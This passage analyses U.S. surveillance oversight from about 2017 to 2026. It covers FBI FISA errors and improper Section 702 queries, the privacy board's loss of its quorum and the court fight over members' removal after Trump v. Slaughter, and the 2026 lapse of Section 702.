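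The procedures the FBI wrote after that earlier scandal were still in force. They required agents to keep a file, called a Woods file after the lawyer who designed the system, with a document supporting each fact in an application. Horowitz next checked how well agents kept these files.

### Twenty-nine more applications

The auditors selected 29 applications to watch Americans, from both terrorism and spying investigations. The FBI could not produce a Woods file for four of them. Each of the other 25 contained errors or facts that its file did not adequately support, according to Gordon (2020) in Lawfare. They averaged about 20 problems each.

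The inspector general recommended that the FBI make a full inventory to confirm that every application had a file. WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI's FISA Applications* reported that the FBI accepted the findings and said the changes its director had ordered in December would fix the problems.

This is poor record-keeping, but it does not mean that the FBI had watched 29 people without good reason, since a fact with no document behind it may still be true. The court ordered the Justice Department to assess the errors in its own applications, and the Department later told the court that very few were material and that none would have changed a judge's decision.

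The audit could also miss serious omissions, because the auditors checked only whether a document supported each fact that the FBI had included. Many of the serious errors about Page were omissions, and an agent could keep a perfect Woods file while leaving out everything in the target's favor. To find omissions, a reviewer has to read the whole case file, as Horowitz's staff did for Page over about 20 months.

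Justice Department lawyers had been checking the accuracy of applications for years. But they told FBI field offices in advance which applications they would examine, so agents had time to collect missing documents. The inspector general chose the applications himself and looked at the files as he found them.

### The FBI's search box

Meanwhile the court was dealing with a larger problem at the FBI, where many agents ignored or did not understand the standard for U.S.-person queries of Section 702 data. A query had to be reasonably likely to turn up foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

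Judge Boasberg refused to approve the FBI's rules in October 2018 partly because of the dispute over record-keeping and partly because of the FBI's batch queries, in which an agent runs many names at once under a single justification. Over four days in March 2017, against the advice of its own lawyers, the FBI had used such queries to search for more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to its buildings and computer systems.

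The government offered a partial remedy in which an FBI lawyer would have to approve some large batch queries before anyone read the results, according to Lawfare, but agents would still not have to write down their reasons for searching for an individual American. The government agreed to require written reasons only after it lost its appeal in 2019. In its *Order In Response To Querying Violations* (2021), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court repeated the reasoning behind this requirement, which was that an agent who had to write a justification would stop and apply the training.

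The written reasons did not stop improper queries, and Justice Department lawyers kept finding them in the samples they reviewed. Agents had searched for information about repair workers who came to an FBI office, applicants to a community program, and victims who came to report a crime.

The largest count, some 278,000 improper FBI searches, appeared in an opinion that Judge Rudolph Contreras signed on April 21, 2022. Agents had looked up people arrested during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd, and suspects in the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. One analyst ran a batch query on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, of whom only a handful had enough of a foreign connection to justify a search. The public learned this 13 months later, from ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2021 FISA Section 702 Certification* (2023).

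Many of these improper searches probably gave agents no messages to read, since most Americans do not write to foreign intelligence targets. But the donors' political activity had prompted the search for their messages, and an agent who found any could have read them without a judge's permission.

### Why the court kept saying yes

Judge Contreras called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread" but approved the certifications. He had to decide whether the FBI would probably apply its rules reasonably over the following year, and the FBI had recently changed how it searched the data. In June 2021 it reset its software to leave Section 702 data out of a search unless the agent asked for it. It also began to require a lawyer's approval for large batch queries. Contreras warned that if these steps failed, the court might have to reduce the number of FBI employees who could see the data.

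The case for his decision is that a judge should not reject a program over faults the agency has begun to fix. FBI searches of Americans were a small part of a program that the NSA and CIA also used, and nobody disputed that the program as a whole produced valuable intelligence. The official count of the FBI's U.S.-person queries also fell, from almost 3 million in 2021 to about 119,000 in 2022, though a single investigation of foreign hacking accounts for a large share of the 2021 total. In 2023 the count fell by about half, to 57,094. According to The Record's *FBI Section 702 FISA warrantless searches down in 2023*, the official report did not separate proper from improper searches, so the falling total does not by itself show that agents were obeying the rules.

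Critics could answer that the judges had heard such promises before. The court approved the FBI's amended rules in 2019 and the program again in 2020, each time partly because new training and record-keeping might help. An agency that can always offer another remedy has little reason to fear a refusal. Even a refusal would not have stopped the collection immediately, because the government would have had time to correct the defect or appeal.

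The change to the software probably did more than the training. Collyer had identified the same design fault at the NSA in April 2017, when she wrote that analysts should have to opt in. The FBI used a similar default for four more years. The court reviewed both agencies' rules every year and knew about the fault, but it did not order the FBI to make the change.

### The Board loses its quorum

The Board played almost no part in the first of these cases. Medine had resigned as chairman in July 2016, and the Board lost its quorum when two more members left in January 2017. Soon only one member, Elisebeth Collins (formerly Cook), remained. Staff could continue work that the members had already approved, but the Board could not issue reports or open new reviews.

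The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lacked a quorum when Congress renewed Section 702 for six years in January 2018. Lawmakers therefore debated the end of "about" collection and the first wave of query violations without a new report from the Board, the only body that had studied the whole program. The Senate restored the quorum in October 2018 by confirming three members, including Adam Klein as chairman.

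### The XKeyscore report

The restored Board finished a study of XKeyscore, an NSA tool that Snowden revealed in 2013. Analysts use it to search emails, chats, browsing records and other internet data that the agency collects abroad. The NSA runs it under a presidential order on intelligence rather than the 1978 Act, so the FISA court does not review it, and the Board was its only independent overseer outside Congress.

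The Board approved a classified report on the NSA's XKeyscore program in December 2020. Travis LeBlanc, a Democratic member, voted against it, and a declassified version of his reasons became public in June 2021. He complained that the majority had described the program without investigating it. He said the Board had not asked how many Americans XKeyscore affected, how much data it handled, what it cost or how many attacks it had helped prevent. He also objected that the NSA had produced no written legal analysis of the tool until 2016, and that the majority had not tested that analysis against recent Supreme Court decisions on digital privacy. He thought the Board should have pressed harder to make its findings public.

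The NSA said it had conducted proper legal reviews. The members who approved the report made recommendations to the agency, and their staff had worked on the subject for years. A descriptive report can also help the congressional committees that read it, since few people outside the NSA understand such a system. Readers without clearances could not tell who was right, because they could see the dissent but not the report.

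In the Board's 2014 study of the telephone program, members tested the officials' success stories. The Board had the same legal right to records when it studied XKeyscore, but a leak, an angry Congress and several members determined to test the program's value had also helped in 2014. If LeBlanc's account is right, access to records was not enough to produce the same kind of report.

### Three to two on court approval

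The Board published its second full report on Section 702 on September 28, 2023. The law was due to expire at the end of that year, and all five members wanted Congress to renew it. Chair Sharon Bradford Franklin, LeBlanc and Edward Felten also wanted to require FISA court approval for U.S.-person queries, which Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno opposed. The vote followed party lines, with the three Democrats in the majority.

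Under the majority's plan, an agent who searched for an American and found messages would need the court's permission to read them, with exceptions such as emergencies. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the plan did not require a warrant based on probable cause, which some members of Congress wanted. In 2014, only two Board members had supported requiring court approval in advance.

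The majority's best evidence concerned the value of U.S.-person queries. The FBI made nearly 5 million of them from 2019 to 2022, and the majority found that the government had given little justification for them, according to passages that the Brennan Center collected from the report. Officials could easily show that the program as a whole was useful, but they struggled to find cases in which searching for an American had mattered. Franklin wrote that their warnings that court approval would do harm therefore "ring hollow". LeBlanc added that court approval would reduce errors and build public trust.

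Williams and DiZinno replied that court approval would burden the agencies without evidence that it would do much for privacy. They said it could also harm privacy, because agents would have to investigate an American further to gather enough facts for a judge. They warned that hostile foreign activity would become "substantially more difficult to detect", according to *PCLOB report further divides FISA Section 702 reauthorization talks* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But in an annex quoted by The Washington Times (2023), they cited the FBI's surveillance of the Trump campaign adviser as an abuse and called for new rules on revealing Americans' names in intelligence reports.

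The Biden administration also opposed the plan. Its officials warned that waiting for a judge could slow urgent terrorism and espionage cases, according to PBS's *A key U.S. government surveillance tool should face new limits, a privacy* (2023). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a separate group of outside advisers, had studied U.S.-person queries that summer and rejected a warrant rule, but it recommended barring the FBI from searching the data when its only purpose was to find evidence of crimes unrelated to national security.

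Both sides claimed to protect Americans, and "defensive" queries show why. Suppose the FBI learns that foreign hackers are attacking American power companies. It may be able to identify and warn the companies that were breached by searching Section 702 data for the companies' email addresses. Officials feared that a court could not approve such searches in time. A rule requiring court approval could exempt searches when the victim consents, but the FBI may not want to tell a company about a secret investigation before knowing whether the company is a victim or whether an employee is helping the hackers.

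The objection about extra investigation applies more strongly to a probable-cause warrant than to the Board's plan. Since the 2019 changes, FBI agents have had to write down the facts that justify a U.S.-person query, and under that plan the court could review much the same statement.

The number of requests would depend on how often queries turned up messages that an agent wanted to read. If the FBI made 57,094 queries a year and one in fifty did so, the court would receive about 1,140 requests, more than three times the 352 applications it received in 2024. The court's eleven part-time judges would need help, though each request would be much shorter than an application to watch someone. If the rule covered every query, the court would receive more than 150 requests a day.

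The majority had the stronger argument about evidence, because the agencies were best placed to find good examples and had years to find them. The argument about errors is less certain. A judge who sees only the FBI's statement may approve an improper query, just as four judges approved the surveillance of Carter Page. But the donor search would have been hard to justify in writing to anyone outside the FBI.

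### Who found what

| Overseer | Errors found | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting, including Justice Department reviews | Improper FBI queries, some 278,000 in one opinion | Violations continued from at least 2017 to 2021 | New software settings and lawyers' approval for large batch queries |
| Inspectors general | Banned NSA searches; 17 errors and omissions about Page; missing files or faulty facts in 29 of 29 other applications | Up to five years for the NSA searches; about three years for Page | The NSA ended "about" collection; the FBI revised its applications process |
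| FISA court | No hidden violations; a legal defect in the FBI's record-keeping | Seven months after the government filed its 2018 rules | Records of U.S.-person queries and written reasons for reading the results |
| The Board | No hidden violations; weak evidence that U.S.-person queries were valuable | Nine years after its first report on Section 702 | Advice on court approval that Congress did not take |

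The inspectors general found the most serious errors. Unlike the judges, they could choose a subject, open the underlying files and question the people who had written the applications. But they could not order an agency to change, as the court could. The NSA gave up "about" collection only after its inspector general's findings reached a judge who was withholding approval.

Horowitz's work also depended on luck, because Page had advised a presidential candidate and members of both parties were fighting over the investigation. No one in Congress would have demanded a review for an unknown engineer in Chicago. Inspectors general also lack secure tenure, since the President can remove them after giving Congress notice and reasons.

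Self-reporting uncovered the most violations, partly because FBI searches leave records that reviewers can sample, while omissions from applications do not. The Board did worst at finding violations, but that was never its main job. It was the only one of the four that publicly asked whether searching for information about Americans was worth the risk.

### The 2024 law

Congress extended Section 702 briefly at the end of 2023 and then argued over it until April. President Biden signed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act on April 20, 2024. The Record reported that the act made the FBI's internal reforms law and added stricter limits and penalties.

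FBI employees now needed approval from a supervisor or a lawyer before making a U.S.-person query, except in an emergency. The FBI's deputy director had to approve queries about elected officials, political candidates and news organizations, which included some of the most sensitive cases reviewers had found. The law banned most queries made only to find evidence of a crime, as the President's advisers had recommended. It also required the Justice Department to audit every FBI U.S.-person query within 180 days, instead of auditing only samples.

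Congress responded to the other cases as well. It removed the power to resume "about" collection that the 2018 law had left the government. For applications to watch named people, it required sworn statements about accuracy and restricted the use of political opposition research and news reports. But it also widened the range of businesses that the government could order to help with Section 702 collection. Privacy groups objected that the new wording could reach companies that merely had access to communications equipment.

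These changes still let the executive branch decide whether to search. A supervisor can approve a search faster than a judge can, and a complete audit can find patterns that a judge who sees one request at a time would miss. But the supervisor works for the same agency as the agent, and the audit comes after someone has read the messages.

On April 12 the House rejected, on a 212 to 212 tie, an amendment that would have required a warrant for U.S.-person queries, with exceptions for emergencies, consent and some cyberattacks. A week later the Senate voted 50 to 42 against a narrower version, which would have let agents search without a warrant but required one to read the results. Supporters in both parties cited the FBI's violations, while opponents said the new internal controls should have time to work.

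The bill originally renewed Section 702 for five years. House leaders cut the term to two after a group of Republicans blocked the first attempt to bring the bill to the floor. Congress would therefore have to vote again by April 2026, with two years of audits under the new rules to consider.

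## 2025 and 2026: the removal of Board members and the court cases over it

In January 2025 the Board was working on a report to inform Congress's next vote on Section 702. It had three Democrats, Edward Felten, Travis LeBlanc and Sharon Bradford Franklin, who was the chair. Beth Williams was the only Republican, and the fifth seat was empty. On January 21, the day after President Trump returned to office, the White House asked the three Democrats to resign.

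### Six days in January 2025

Trent Morse, the deputy director of presidential personnel, emailed the resignation requests and gave no reason. Anyone who had not resigned by close of business on January 23 would lose their position.

Judge Walton, who had dealt with the alert list in 2009, later heard the dispute as an ordinary trial judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He recounted the next few days in his opinion. On January 23, Williams told the staff that the three Democrats would be out that evening and had employees stay late to carry out the removals. But LeBlanc and Felten kept working until Monday, January 27, when Morse told Williams to go ahead. Williams then had the staff cut off their email and their access to the offices. Morse wrote to their private email addresses that their positions had ended four days earlier, at 5:01 p.m. on January 23. When LeBlanc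 asked for a copy of the President's official action, Morse answered that the email was the official action.

Parts of this account come from LeBlanc and Felten, who heard them from the Board's staff. The government objected that this was hearsay but did not otherwise dispute the facts, so Walton accepted them.

Franklin lost only a few days of her term, because her extension was due to end on January 29. LeBlanc's term ran until January 2028. Felten's term also ended on January 29, but the law lets a member stay for up to a year if no successor has taken office. If the President had done nothing, the Board would have dropped to three members at the end of the month and kept its quorum. Removing either Felten or LeBlanc was enough to end the quorum. Trump had first nominated both men in 2018.

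Besides the Section 702 report, the two men had been working on the Board's required half-yearly report to Congress and a study of facial recognition in aviation security. According to the case record from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, their complaint alleged that the sole purpose of the removals was to deny the Board a quorum and keep Congress uninformed. The President kept the only Republican member, which is consistent with that allegation. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) recounts that he also dismissed dozens of officials from other independent commissions, on the theory that no law can protect such officials from removal by the President. The Board's members may have been removed as part of that broader campaign, regardless of what the Board was about to publish.

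### Judge Walton finds an unwritten protection

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025. The government conceded that it had no cause to remove them, so Walton had to decide whether the 2007 law that made the Board independent protected its members from dismissal at will and, if so, whether that protection was constitutional.

Walton agreed with the government that no words in the statute protect members from removal. Under Supreme Court precedent going back to 1897, a fixed term limits how long an official may serve but does not guarantee the full period. The word "independent" doesn't settle the matter either, since it can mean that an agency is not part of any other department. Walton gave most weight to the 2007 revision of the statute, in which Congress still did not limit removal.

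He found the protection in the Board's structure and work instead. In *Severino v. Biden* (2023), the appeals court in Washington had accepted that a law can imply a limit on removal if an agency could not do its job without one. But it ruled against Roger Severino, whom President Biden had dismissed from the council of the Administrative Conference, an advisory body. The Conference mostly helps agencies improve their procedures. It has between 75 and 101 members, roughly half from the executive branch, and its outside members are unpaid and serve three-year terms.

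The Board's members are paid experts who may not hold another federal job. Their six-year terms can outlast a presidency, and they answer to Congress as well as the White House. Walton pointed out that proper oversight often means criticizing the President's policies, as the members had done over telephone records in 2014 and U.S.-person queries in 2023. He concluded that Congress could not have intended them to do this under threat of dismissal.

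The government raised two good objections. First, it argued that if a statute's silence protects officials, they might be safe even after serious misconduct, which is more protection than Congress gives when it explicitly limits removal. Walton answered that courts could read the implied limit to allow removal for cause. Second, the government noted that the President may remove inspectors general, who also oversee the executive branch. Walton replied that an inspector general works under the general supervision of an agency head, while the Board has no such supervisor.

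On the constitutional question, Walton relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from removal. Later rulings had narrowed that decision to expert bodies with several members and no substantial executive power. Walton held that the Board was such a body.

On May 21, 2025, the judge declared the removals void and ordered the Board to treat both men as members. He refused to suspend the order while the government appealed, so the Board had three lawful members for almost six weeks.

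### The appeals court disagrees

On July 1, 2025, the appeals court suspended Walton's order. To grant this kind of stay, a court predicts who will win and judges who would suffer more in the meantime, but it does not decide the appeal.

The three judges reasoned that the Board's members are "principal officers", the highest class of federal appointee, because they report only to the President. The President can normally dismiss such officers at will. Congress may sometimes limit that power, but only in very clear language, and the Board's statute contains none.

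The judges then rejected Walton's inference from structure and function. They read the Supreme Court's decisions as adding an unwritten protection from removal only for officials who decide cases, such as the members of a commission that ruled on war claims in the 1950s. The Board decides no cases, but analyzes what agencies do and gives advice.

Walton and the appeals judges disagreed mainly over whether the Board is enough like a tribunal for courts to infer that its members are protected from removal. A person with a claim before a tribunal has a right to a decision by someone neither side can fire, and nobody has a comparable legal right to an honest report from the Board. But a report, like a judgment, loses most of its value if readers suspect that its writers were afraid of one of the parties, so Walton had good reason to see a resemblance. The precedents favored the appeals judges,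 because no Supreme Court decision had inferred protection for a body that only investigates and advises.

LeBlanc and Felten also argued that without them the Board could not do the work Congress had assigned it. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had heard the same argument about the National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between employers and unions, and still kept a dismissed member out of office during the litigation.

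On July 18, the full appeals court refused to reconsider the stay. The court had planned to hear the appeal in late October, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2025), the Oregon Democrat who led the lawmakers' brief for the removed members. But on October 1 the judges took the case off the calendar until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

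### Slaughter: the end of the 1935 rule

Rebecca Slaughter was a commissioner of the FTC, which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed the President to remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump removed her without claiming any of these. A trial judge reinstated her, and the appeals court would not suspend the order, because the Supreme Court had upheld the same law in 1935. The Supreme Court then suspended the order and took the case.

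On June 29, 2026, it ruled for the President by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts's argument, as the Congressional Research Service sets it out, runs as follows:

1. The Constitution gives "the executive power" to one person, the President.
2. An official who uses some of that power is therefore using the President's power.
3. The President cannot be responsible for how officials use it unless he can dismiss them. The Constitution does not mention removal, but Roberts held that its structure requires this. He also relied on the debates of the first Congress, in 1789, over the first three executive departments.
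4. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies on behalf of the United States. All of these are uses of executive power.
5. Congress therefore cannot protect the FTC's commissioners from removal at will.

Roberts presented the result as the last step in a series of rulings that had been weakening *Humphrey's Executor* since the 1980s. He wrote that if anything remained of that decision, the Court was overruling it.

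Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that the Constitution's drafters never debated removal at their convention and that lawyers in the next century disagreed about it. She argued that judges should not use such a mixed record to strike down an arrangement Congress has relied on since 1887, when it created the first modern independent agency. She also predicted chaos in the lower courts because the majority had not said how far its reasoning reached.

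The majority left several groups of officials for later cases, including judges of specialized tribunals outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court, and "inferior officers", who work under a department head. Roberts declined to define the limits of executive power because the FTC fell well within them.

### Cook: the exception for the Federal Reserve

The same day, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook*. Lisa Cook sits on the Federal Reserve's board, and the law allows the President to remove her only for cause. Trump said he had cause, citing allegations of mortgage fraud that she denied. A trial judge kept her in office during her lawsuit, and a divided appeals court left that order in place. The government then asked the Supreme Court to let the President remove her while the suit continued, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves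 the Fed's Independence*.

The justices ruled against the President on the narrow ground that the administration had not given Cook a chance to argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). They also upheld the rule that protects her, a decision the Congressional Research Service attributes to what the Court called the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". Sotomayor asked why only an agency that sets monetary policy should be exempt from the rule in *Slaughter*, and how closely it must continue to resemble its predecessors to stay exempt.

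This exception does little to help LeBlanc, because the Board dates from 2004 and he has no older institution to cite as a precedent for it. Two dismissed members of the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, have a better claim to the exception. Banking Dive reports that they argue Congress modeled their agency on the Federal Reserve.

| Who challenged removal | What the body does | Protection written in the law | Result |
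|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughter, Federal Trade Commission | Writes rules, decides cases, sues companies | Yes | President may remove at will |
| Gwynne Wilcox, National Labor Relations Board | Decides labor disputes | Yes | Appeals court allowed the removal; Supreme Court refused her case |
| Cook, Federal Reserve | Sets monetary policy | Yes | Protection upheld |
| LeBlanc and Felten, the Board | Investigates and advises | No | Argued on appeal in November 2026 |

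Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter* reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear Wilcox's case in October 2026, leaving open what *Slaughter* means for a body that mostly decides cases. The refusal sets no precedent and, for now, leaves the lower courts to work out *Slaughter*'s limits.

### Does a body that only advises use executive power?

LeBlanc's constitutional argument is better than Slaughter's was. The majority wrote that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties", and gave rules, rulings and lawsuits as examples. The Board does none of these things and cannot even issue its own subpoenas.

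An older Supreme Court case, *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), also helps him. The justices held that the members of the Federal Election Commission whom Congress itself had appointed could not enforce the law, because that was a job for properly appointed executive officers. But those members could gather and publish information, since Congress could have given the same work to one of its own committees. The Board's work of studying surveillance programs and reporting on them looks much like the work of such a committee.

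The government can answer that Congress put the Board in the executive branch, not in Congress as a committee, and that its members use a legal right to open the files of other executive agencies. On the strict reading of *Slaughter*, any power an executive body has belongs to the President. Roberts accepted that some offices Congress creates lack executive power, but his examples were the regular federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Neither is an ordinary agency that advises the President.

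The Board's advisory work probably falls outside the *Slaughter* rule, but LeBlanc could still lose the case. *Slaughter* concerns whether Congress may protect officials from removal, and he must also show that Congress did protect Board members. Walton's reading of the statute relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, because the appeals court had drawn its test for unwritten protections partly from that decision. Now that *Humphrey's Executor* has been overruled, judges have less reason to assume that Congress meant to follow its model without saying so. They could rule for the President on the statute alone, without deciding whether giving advice is an exercise of executive power.

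The D.C. Circuit took up *LeBlanc* again after *Slaughter*. According to the court's list of recordings, Judges Karen Henderson, Cornelia Pillard and Harry Edwards heard the case on November 17, 2026. None of them had taken part in the 2025 stay. They also heard the credit union case that day, so *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) refers to two obscure government boards. A third case concerned control of the US Institute of Peace, which Congress created to work on conflicts abroad. Four days before the hearing, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to side with the removed members and warned that the outcome could affect other agencies. James works at the Brennan Center, which had filed the lawmakers' brief.

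The judges had announced no decision by early December 2026.

A court victory would also come too late to restore the Board's quorum. Felten's extra year ended on January 29, 2026, so only LeBlanc could return. He and Williams would make two members, one short of a quorum. The President could keep the Board without a quorum by nominating nobody, as happened for years after 2008, and no court has suggested that it could order him to make nominations.

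### The case for presidential control

Voters can remove a President but not a member of the Board. If members could serve out their terms whatever the President thought of them, no elected official would have to answer for how they used public authority. Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that the power to dismiss keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). The appeals court made the same point about the Board when it granted the stay.

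Board members have real authority. They can read some of the government's most sensitive files and take up the time of the people who run its programs. Their reports can also change policy, as the 2014 telephone report helped to do. Suppose a majority misunderstood a program and campaigned against it, Congress ended it, and an attack followed. Voters would blame the President, who could reasonably object that he had never chosen those members and could not replace them.

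Supporters of presidential control can add that Congress doesn't need an executive branch body whose members are protected from removal, because it has its own intelligence committees and auditors, which the President cannot dismiss. If Congress wants a watchdog independent of the President, it could build one in the legislative branch and argue with the agencies directly over access. That would make clear which elected officials were responsible for the watchdog.

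### The case for protection

The Board oversees the executive branch, and under the government's theory the President, who heads that branch, decides whether Board members keep their jobs. Even if the President dismisses no one, a member who expects to lose the post over a critical finding may soften it. Nobody else would know, whereas the members could see the White House's edits in 2007, and one resigned over them.

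Supporters of protection from removal can also argue from accountability, since voters can hold a President responsible for a secret program only if somebody tells them about it. When the FTC fines a company, the company knows and can complain. Most people whose messages the NSA collects never find out, so a report by a cleared outsider may be the only way the public hears about a problem. A President who can dismiss that outsider has some control over the information voters need to judge him.

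For-cause protection would also constrain a President less at the Board than at an agency that gives orders. He can reject any of the Board's recommendations without having to stop a program, as the Biden administration did when the Board recommended court approval for U.S.-person queries. He would lose only the ability to choose his critics, and he could still remove a member who leaked secrets or did no work.

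For a body that can only report, the policy case for protecting members from removal is stronger than the case against it. The fear of unaccountable power fits an agency that makes rules or punishes people, and the Board does neither. A mistaken majority on the Board is a real risk, but Congress and the President would both have to act on the mistake before it did any harm. The government has the better argument on the law as written, however, because Congress left a limit on removal out of the 2007 law.

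Congress could add an explicit rule, which the Board's statute now lacks, that members can be removed only for cause. The President would probably have to sign the bill, or two thirds of both houses would have to override his veto. A court would then have to decide whether giving advice is an exercise of executive power.

The Congressional Research Service lists other tools that remain available after *Slaughter*, including rules that an agency may act only with a quorum or a supermajority. At a regulator, such rules can restrain a President, who cannot use the agency against anyone until the Senate has confirmed enough members. At a watchdog, they help a President who would rather not hear from it, because he can stop it from acting by removing members. Removals left the Board without a quorum in January 2025.

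### What one member can do

In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, the Board adopted a sub-quorum policy to prepare for a shortage of members. The government later filed the policy in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to show that the removals had not shut the agency down. Government lawyers told the court that the policy allowed staff to continue projects that a full Board had opened, and allowed staff and individual members to publish reports in their own names.

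The policy keeps the office running, but a one-member Board has no dissents, and disagreement among members made the earlier reports useful. Brand and Cook's dissents in 2014 forced the majority to defend its reading of the law. In 2021 the public learned that the XKeyscore study might lack depth, but only because LeBlanc had voted against it and explained why. A sole member also directs the staff who write the reports, and no colleague can ask them to look at something else.

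LeBlanc and Felten had told Walton that without them the Board was unlikely to finish its Section 702 report before Congress had to act. The government called that speculative and said a short update to the 2023 report would take much less time. A report came out in April 2026, the month the law was due to expire, but it was the work of the staff rather than the Board.

The staff report supported the program. The staff wrote that information from Section 702 appeared in 63 percent of the articles in the President's daily intelligence brief, and that the FBI made 7,413 U.S.-person queries in 2025. They also cited the agencies' rates of compliance with the rules.

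The first figure shows how much the government uses the program, which hardly anyone disputed. In 2023 the members disagreed about court approval for U.S.-person queries. The 63 percent has no bearing on that question because it covers the whole program, most of which concerns foreigners.

The number of queries is more informative. The FBI made 57,094 queries about Americans in 2023 and 7,413 in 2025, a drop of 87 percent over a period in which the 2024 law took effect. The drop weakens Williams's 2023 argument that court approval would burden the agencies too much. If one query in fifty turned up messages that an agent wanted to read, the FISA court would receive about 150 requests a year, compared with more than 1,100 at the 2023 level. Opponents of court approval could fairly reply that fewer searches also mean less of a problem for judges to solve.

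A compliance rate should be reported with the number of queries. If agents followed the rules 99 percent of the time, about 74 of 7,413 queries would be improper, compared with about 30,000 of the almost 3 million queries in 2021. The rate also measures only whether searches met the standard, not whether they found anything useful. The 2023 majority's main complaint was that the government had shown little value from searching for Americans.

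Senator Wyden criticized the report, and the Board defended it. Nextgov/FCW reported that the report's publication had raised questions about the Board's independence. Williams had voted against court approval in 2023, and two of the three members who outvoted her were in court trying to get their seats back. These facts don't show that the staff's numbers are wrong, and the staff had a legal right to the files and knew the subject. But a favorable report from an agency whose other members the President has removed is weaker evidence than the same report from a full Board, because readers cannot tell whether the agency could have published a critical one.

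Williams's term ended on January 29, 2026, and she has stayed on under the same rule that would have let Felten serve an extra year. Her extra year ends on January 29, 2027. Unless the Senate confirms her again or confirms someone else by then, the Board will have no members, or only LeBlanc if he wins his appeal.

### The agreement on European data

The Board also has a role in an agreement that thousands of companies use to send personal data from Europe to the United States. Under EU law, data can flow freely to a foreign country only if the European Commission finds that the country protects it about as well as the EU does. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier findings in favor of the United States, in 2015 and 2020. In both cases the judges objected to American surveillance, and in 2020 they found that Europeans had no independent body to complain to.

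President Biden responded in October 2022 with an executive order. It told the intelligence agencies to collect no more than was necessary and proportionate, and it created the Data Protection Review Court to rule on complaints from Europeans. The court is part of the executive branch, not the judiciary, and the Attorney General appoints its judges after consulting the Board. The order also encouraged the Board to check the agencies' new rules and to review the complaints process every year. The Commission approved the arrangement, called the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023.

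The removals weakened the outside check on these promises. The executive order stayed in force, and Europeans could still file complaints. But the Commission had counted on the Board to report independently on whether the complaints process worked, and after January 2025 the Board could not adopt a report.

On September 3, 2025, the EU's General Court rejected a request by Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, to annul the agreement. The judges found the review court independent enough, partly because the Attorney General could dismiss its members only for cause and the intelligence agencies could not interfere with their work. They assessed the arrangement as it stood when the Commission approved it in July 2023. The Board had all five members at that time, so the judges did not consider its collapse eighteen months later.

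Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in October 2025. An appeal there deals with errors of law, so it is a poor way to raise events that happened after the Commission's decision. The removals matter more for the Commission, which must keep checking whether American protections still work and can suspend the agreement if they don't. Someone could also bring a new case based on the facts of 2025 and 2026.

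A court hearing a new case would also have to consider *Slaughter*. The General Court relied on a rule that protects the review court's judges from dismissal except for cause. The executive branch made that rule, so a later President could withdraw it without Congress. The judges are also appointed by a department head and decide cases inside the executive branch, and the Supreme Court left open how far a President's power to dismiss extends to such officials.

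## 2026: surveillance continues on a court order after the law expires

While the Board had one member and could not act, the FISA court kept ruling on Section 702. On March 17, 2026, a judge approved the program for another year but objected to how the agencies searched the data it collected. Congress let Section 702 expire on June 12, and the program has continued under that judge's order since. The government missed a September deadline for publishing the ruling, which was still secret in late November.

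### How the law lapsed

The 2024 law set Section 702 to expire on April 20, 2026. President Trump wanted to extend it for 18 months without changes. Two years earlier, he had told Republicans to "KILL FISA," saying the FBI had spied on his campaign, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation (2026). The House could not agree on an 18-month or a five-year extension, so Congress extended the law to April 30, according to the press freedom group CPJ (2026), and then to June 12.

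By early June, lawmakers were moving toward a three-year renewal with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Then Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting Director of National Intelligence. Pulte ran the federal housing finance agency and had used that post to attack the President's opponents. The choice mattered for Section 702 because the Director co-signs its certifications and controls the release of the FISA court's opinions. Democrats who had long supported the program refused to renew it while Pulte was due to take over.

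On June 5 Senate Republicans lost a vote to take up a renewal bill, with Rand Paul and other Republicans voting against it, according to Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026). Six days later the House rejected a short extension, 218 to 198. Seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans against, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Hours later, Trump said he would nominate Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor in New York, as the permanent director, but Pulte would still serve briefly. Both chambers left Washington, and the law expired the night after the House vote. Clayton had his confirmation hearing in July and was running the office by September.

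### The rule that keeps the program running

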